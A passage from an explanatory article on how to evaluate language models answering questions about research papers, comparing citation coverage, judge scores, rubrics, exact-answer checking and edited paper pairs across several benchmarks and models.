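| Model | Section coverage | Share of quotes found in the paper | False-premise score | Judge's accuracy score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 4.97 |
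| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 4.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 4.80 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 4.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 4.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 4.75 |

The judge's accuracy scores range from 4.75 to 5.00, while section coverage ranges from 0.64 to 0.96. On multi-hop questions alone, accuracy ranges from 4.42 to 5.00 and coverage from 0.54 to 0.96. Imran and Solanky conclude that current models are about equally accurate on these questions but differ in the evidence they cite. That may be right, since the judge's instructions give the lowest score to any answer whose main claim contradicts the expected one. If so, even the multi-hop questions were easy for most of the models, and section coverage mainly measures how thoroughly they cite. The judge may instead have been too lenient, and nobody has compared its grades with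 those of human experts.

The sample is small, especially for individual question types. Every false-premise score is a multiple of 1/23, so there were probably 23 of those questions, and the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 is two questions. The multi-hop scores are consistent with 12 or 24 questions.

Using one model family to write the questions and grade the answers could also favour that family. Any advantage in the judge's scores must be small, because Claude Opus 4.7 is only 0.02 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The advantage could be larger in section coverage, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also chose which passages to accept, and the two Gemini models rank first and second on that measure. Imran and Solanky acknowledge the risk of bias and say they have only spot-checked the questions.

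They also ran every model through Open Paper, their company's product for asking questions about papers. It retrieves passages before the model answers, so a missing section may be due to the search rather than the model. The company has a commercial interest in showing that verifiable citations matter.

### Citing evidence and combining it

Citation scores show which passages a model points to, but not what it does with them. A model can cite every section that question B requires and still repeat the gain from the abstract, or do the subtraction correctly and cite only the table:

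| Answer to question B | Sections cited | Token F1 | Section coverage | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The gain rises to 4.1 points" | Abstract, method, appendix | 0.60 | 1.00 | No |
| "0.7" | Appendix | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |

*ResearchQA* has a grading criterion for each multi-hop question that requires the answer to integrate information from every required section. But the judge's published scores cover only accuracy and completeness, so they don't show how often models met that criterion.

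Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. Banerjee and colleagues asked models 50 questions about news articles, each requiring two to four facts from different articles, and checked the answers and the citations separately:

| Model | Correct answer | All evidence cited | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 40% | 28% |

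GPT-5 gave a correct answer with incomplete citations 58% of the time. It cited all the evidence but answered incorrectly on 8% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so on 12%. These are only four and six questions, and the software, which graded answers by matching text, may have rejected some correct answers for their wording.

In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) recommend separating wrong answers from bad citations by scoring citations only on questions the model answered correctly. They tested 18 models this way. GPT-5.2 cited the right passage every time when one passage was enough, but on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions it found 87% of the evidence. Models most often cited the passage that contained the answer and missed the passages for earlier steps.

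When a model doesn't cite a passage, it may have used the passage without citing it, or the passage may not have been necessary for the answer. The second explanation is quite likely on MuSiQue, where Tao and colleagues found that most correct answers stayed correct when they removed a piece of evidence.

This problem may be less common with synthesis questions. Buchmann and Gurevych also asked for the time between two events, which no passage stated. Most models cited the evidence for these questions more completely than for questions whose answer appeared in one of the passages. An exact match with one passage may make a model less likely to use the others. Question B has no such match, because no passage contains 0.7.

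### Short answers that software can check

The simplest way to stop a wrong answer from earning partial credit is to ask for a short answer and accept only the correct value. Xu, Zhao and colleagues did this for questions from QASPER and PeerQA in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026). For each question they stored the type of answer, its value and the accepted ways of writing it. Their software converts numbers to the same unit and requires an exact match unless the paper itself rounds the figure. A list must contain exactly the right items, and an answer that offers two alternatives without choosing one is marked wrong.

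For question B, the stored value would be 0.7 percentage points, so an answer of "0.7" would get full marks and "4.1 points" would get none. The model should put its final answer in a separate field, because a good explanation may mention both numbers.

This kind of scoring takes few resources and gives the same result every time, but it limits what a designer can ask. Xu and colleagues included only questions whose answer is a name, a value, a yes or no, a comparison or a short list. A question about why a caveat weakens a conclusion doesn't fit unless the designer reduces it to a choice such as "too high or too low", which a model can guess. A correct value also doesn't show how the model found it, so the question has to rule out shortcuts.

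### Rubrics that give credit for the inference

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. It can handle longer answers, but it may also reward copying if most of its criteria are facts from the paper. Suppose a rubric for question B gives one point each for the reranker's accuracy, the size of its training set, the baseline's accuracy at that size, and the conclusion that 0.7 points remain. A model that copies the three facts and draws no conclusion gets 75%. If the conclusion is worth five points instead of one, the same answer gets 3 out of 8, or 38%.

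*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights in this way. Human experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 open-ended research tasks, with weights from −5 to 5. One of the six categories of criteria, synthesis, requires an answer to connect information from several sources or parts of the task rather than list facts. Negative weights penalize errors, so a rubric for question B could subtract four points from any answer that presents 4.1 as the fair comparison. The best AI research assistants tested met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed unstated requirements and reasoned poorly about their findings.

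The grader also needs to distinguish comparing two facts from just mentioning them. The grading instructions in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research assistants, separate factual criteria from logical ones. For a logical criterion, the grader must check that the answer makes the required comparison, synthesis or conclusion, and the instructions specify that "surface-level coherence alone is not enough".

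Scoring such criteria separately can reveal weaknesses that are not visible in an average. An unrelated 2025 benchmark, also named *ResearchQA*, uses rubrics for questions drawn from survey articles. The best system covered 75% of the rubric content overall, but covered 52% of the criteria that required a comparison only partly or not at all.

General ratings are less useful. The rubrics that Dou and colleagues used for three of their four multi-paper tasks rate organization, relevance and coverage, and a well-written list of findings could score well on all three. *ScholarStack*'s evaluation also rated synthesis across papers. GPT-6 Astra rated synthesis 3.48 out of 4 for answers based on the system's records and 1.41 for answers based on the full papers. But the record-based answers also scored higher on correctness, completeness, calibration and directness, so the synthesis rating may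 partly reflect a general impression of quality. A criterion that names the required inference ("concludes that 0.7 points of the gain remain") leaves the judge less room to score by general impression.

Writing specific criteria takes time (over 2,800 hours for *ResearchRubrics*), and a rubric can miss a valid inference that its writer didn't think of.

### Pairs of papers that need different answers

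An edit that changes the correct answer, like the one for detecting answers from memory, can also be used for scoring. The model answers the same question about both versions of the paper and earns credit only if it gets both right. A model that ignores the paper gives the same answer twice, so at least one is wrong and it scores zero. Adding more versions, each with a different answer, further reduces the chance of passing by luck.

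Xu and colleagues built such pairs from QASPER and PeerQA papers. They changed a name, a number, the direction of an effect, the winner of a comparison or an item in a list, or turned a yes into a no, and updated every passage that depended on the change. Software then checked that the new answer followed from the edited text, that nothing still supported the old answer and that the edit had created no contradiction. People reviewed all the test pairs before any model received them.

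The pairs revealed a problem that ordinary accuracy would have hidden. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by letting it write answers while a larger model corrected its choice of words at each step. These are the results on QASPER, in percent:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0 | 52.4 |
| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5 | 39.2 |
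| Kept the original answer after the edit, when it had been correct | 20.1 | 35.8 |

The trained model would look better on a leaderboard, although it had become less responsive to the evidence. The same pattern appeared on PeerQA, with smaller changes in accuracy. The effect was strongest on questions where the model favoured the original answer even without the paper. The study used only small models, so a leading model may behave differently.

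Pairs show that an answer depends on the evidence, but a lookup can pass this test too. If an editor changes the reranker's accuracy from 75.3 to 75.8 throughout the paper, a model that copies the new figure answers question A correctly both times. To test synthesis, the edit has to change the answer without changing the passage that a matching model would copy. These edits to the invented paper leave the abstract as it is:

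| Edit | Correct answer to question B | Answer copied from the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Baseline's accuracy with 40,000 examples: 74.6 → 73.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Reranker's training set: 40,000 → 80,000 examples | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| Reranker's training set: 40,000 → 20,000 examples | 4.1 | 4.1 |

A model that gets the first three versions right has very probably used both the method section and the table. The last edit is a bad one because it makes the copied answer correct. These edits test whether a model uses the evidence correctly when it is there, whereas the necessity test deletes evidence to see whether a question needs it.

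The designer also needs a version with an edit that shouldn't change the answer. Otherwise, a model that changes its answer after any edit would seem to be responding to the evidence. When Xu and colleagues reworded the evidence, accuracy stayed within half a point of its level on the original papers. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports a 92% success rate on a similar test for a model trained to search for evidence.

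People need to check the edits. *RAG-Stress* (2026) had annotators examine 1,000 edited passages from general-knowledge and medical questions, and 88.1% met all the criteria, such as supporting the new answer and not revealing the old one. At that rate, about one edited passage in eight would be faulty. *EviScope* (2026) had only 40 base questions but still revised every contradictory passage for the second version of its benchmark.

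Whole papers are harder to edit because their claims depend on each other. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators assessed 92 edits to ten papers. They disagreed most often about edits to conclusions (40%) and findings (33%), partly because changes such as adding the word "significant" had ambiguous effects. Editing a number in a table is safer, as long as the editor also finds every sentence that repeats or relies on it.
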